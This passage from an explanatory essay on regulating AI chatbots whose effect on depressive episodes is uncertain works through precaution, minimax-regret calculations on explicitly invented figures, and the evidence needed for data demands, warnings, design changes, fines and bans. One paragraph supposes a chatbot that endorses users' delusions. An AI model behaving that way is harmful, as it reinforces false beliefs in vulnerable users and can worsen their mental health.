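The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known reply in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that regulation carries its own risks, so a principle that forbids any potentially harmful step forbids both regulating and not regulating. The WHO avoided this problem because nobody thought babies needed screens. A chatbot that talks someone through a suicidal night is a harder case because restricting it might lead to deaths. More moderate versions of precaution address Sunstein's objection by requiring proportionate measures. In a 2000 communication, the European Commission wrote that precautionary measures should reflect an examination of costs and benefits, and that authorities should review them as new evidence arrives. This form of precaution is close to what Orben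 and Matias propose.

### A decision on the invented range

All three positions can be turned into rules and applied to the same numbers. Suppose the regulator accepts the two assumptions that narrowed the invented range, so that heavy use causes between 0 and 222 extra episodes. A proposed measure would avert half of the extra episodes, however many there are. Its expense and inconvenience together are as bad as 40 episodes.

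Regret is the difference between the result of the regulator's choice and the result of the best choice it could have made had it known the truth.

| Invented data | Regret if there are no extra episodes | Regret if there are 222 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the measure | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 71 | 71 |

If heavy use is harmless, the measure wastes the equivalent of 40 episodes. If it causes 222 episodes, doing nothing forgoes 111 averted episodes but saves the cost of 40, a regret of 71. The minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smaller, so here the regulator adopts the measure. For any cost c, the measure is worth taking if:

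c < 111 − c

Under this rule, a regulator acts if the action costs less than the equivalent of 55.5 episodes. A regulator who valued an avoided episode at £10,000, also an invented figure, could spend up to £555,000. Charles Manski, who developed the bounds, has long recommended this rule for decisions where the data give only a range.

Someone who treats harm as zero until a study proves otherwise would accept no burden from the measure. Someone who prepares for the worst case would accept a burden equivalent to up to 111 episodes, the number the measure would avert if the true figure were 222, the top of the range. Minimax regret sets the limit halfway between, at 55.5. A regulator who assigns probability q to the true figure being 222, and otherwise takes it to be zero, would accept up to 111 × q, which is also 55.5 when the chance is even.

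The rule depends only on the ends of the range, so its result is sensitive to who sets them. A critic who rejects the assumption that heavy users are at least as prone to episodes can raise the upper end to 440, which raises the acceptable cost to 110. A provider who rejects the assumption that heavy use never prevents an episode can change the range much more. With no assumptions, it runs from 2,360 episodes prevented to 440 caused. If the measure halves the chatbot's effect in both directions, adopting it could allow up to 1,180 episodes that the chatbot would have prevented, while doing nothing could allow up to 220 that the measure would have prevented. The measure then fails the rule even if it is free. The dispute over whether heavy use can prevent episodes therefore matters more to this decision than making the usage data any more precise.

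The regulator can apply the 40-episode measure to only some heavy users. If the cost is proportional to the number of people covered, covering 64% of them reduces the largest regret from 40 to about 26. Choosing the 64% at random would also make the policy a trial, and the result might settle whether to cover the rest.

### Five actions and the evidence for each

A demand for data needs the least evidence. The range of possible effects must be wide enough to change the decision, but the regulator doesn't need to have found harm. In the example above, the regulator who adopts the measure risks a regret of 40 episodes. Data that quickly settled the effect would remove that risk, so they would be worth as much as avoiding up to 40 episodes. The regulator also has to consider privacy, since a demand for transcripts intrudes on users more than a demand for totals.

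European law already allows some of this. Under the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the AI Office can require information from providers that build both a model and the system based on it. It can also order them to keep data, and it can appoint outside experts to help with monitoring. But these powers are for enforcing the act's own duties and do not give the office a general right to study depression.

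Comparing warnings, design changes and bans requires figures for their costs and benefits, and the figures below are invented. If the range starts at zero, the minimax-regret rule favours an action when the upper end exceeds twice the action's cost divided by the share of extra episodes it prevents.

| Action (invented data) | Share of extra episodes averted | Cost, in episodes | The upper end must exceed |
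|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 5% | 2 | 80 |
| Design change | 50% | 40 | 160 |
| Ban on heavy use | 100% | 400 | 800 |

With an upper end of 222, the warning and the design change pass and the ban fails. Different assumptions about each action's downsides could change the order. A warning can also do harm. In 2004 the FDA required its strongest kind of warning on antidepressants for young people, after pooled trials showed suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on a placebo. Christine Lu and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2014 that antidepressant use among the young then fell and drug poisonings rose. Critics disputed whether poisonings were a good measure of suicide attempts, and other things may have changed at the same time. Still, a warning that frightened lonely people away from a helpful chatbot could do more harm than two episodes.

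A design change can remove a harm while keeping the benefits, an advantage the table does not show. Suppose the provider stops its chatbot from endorsing delusions, and this prevents half of any extra episodes without reducing the benefits. The possibility that heavy use prevents 2,360 episodes then no longer counts against the change. Even with no assumptions about who uses chatbots or whether they help, the change is worth making if its drawbacks are less bad than 110 episodes. The evidence is also easier to get, because the provider can randomise a single feature but not heavy use.

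To fine a provider for withholding data or skipping a risk assessment, an authority must prove what the provider did, which does not require a causal diagram. Before the AI Office decides that a company has broken the AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. Fining a provider for making people ill would be much harder, because the authority would have to show an effect on health, and an estimated range that includes zero does not show one. Regulators who want their penalties to survive an appeal therefore have good reason to base them on duties to measure, disclose and preserve evidence.

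A ban removes any benefits of a product along with its harms, so it needs evidence about both. To ban heavy use in general, the authority would need to show that the harm is large and that few people depend on the chatbot to stay well. The invented data support neither claim. A temporary suspension of one faulty version needs less evidence, because users can return to the previous version and the provider can restore the new one if the alarm was false. If an authority measured people's mental health for a year before a longer ban, it could at least use the ban as a natural experiment and lift it if nobody's health improved.
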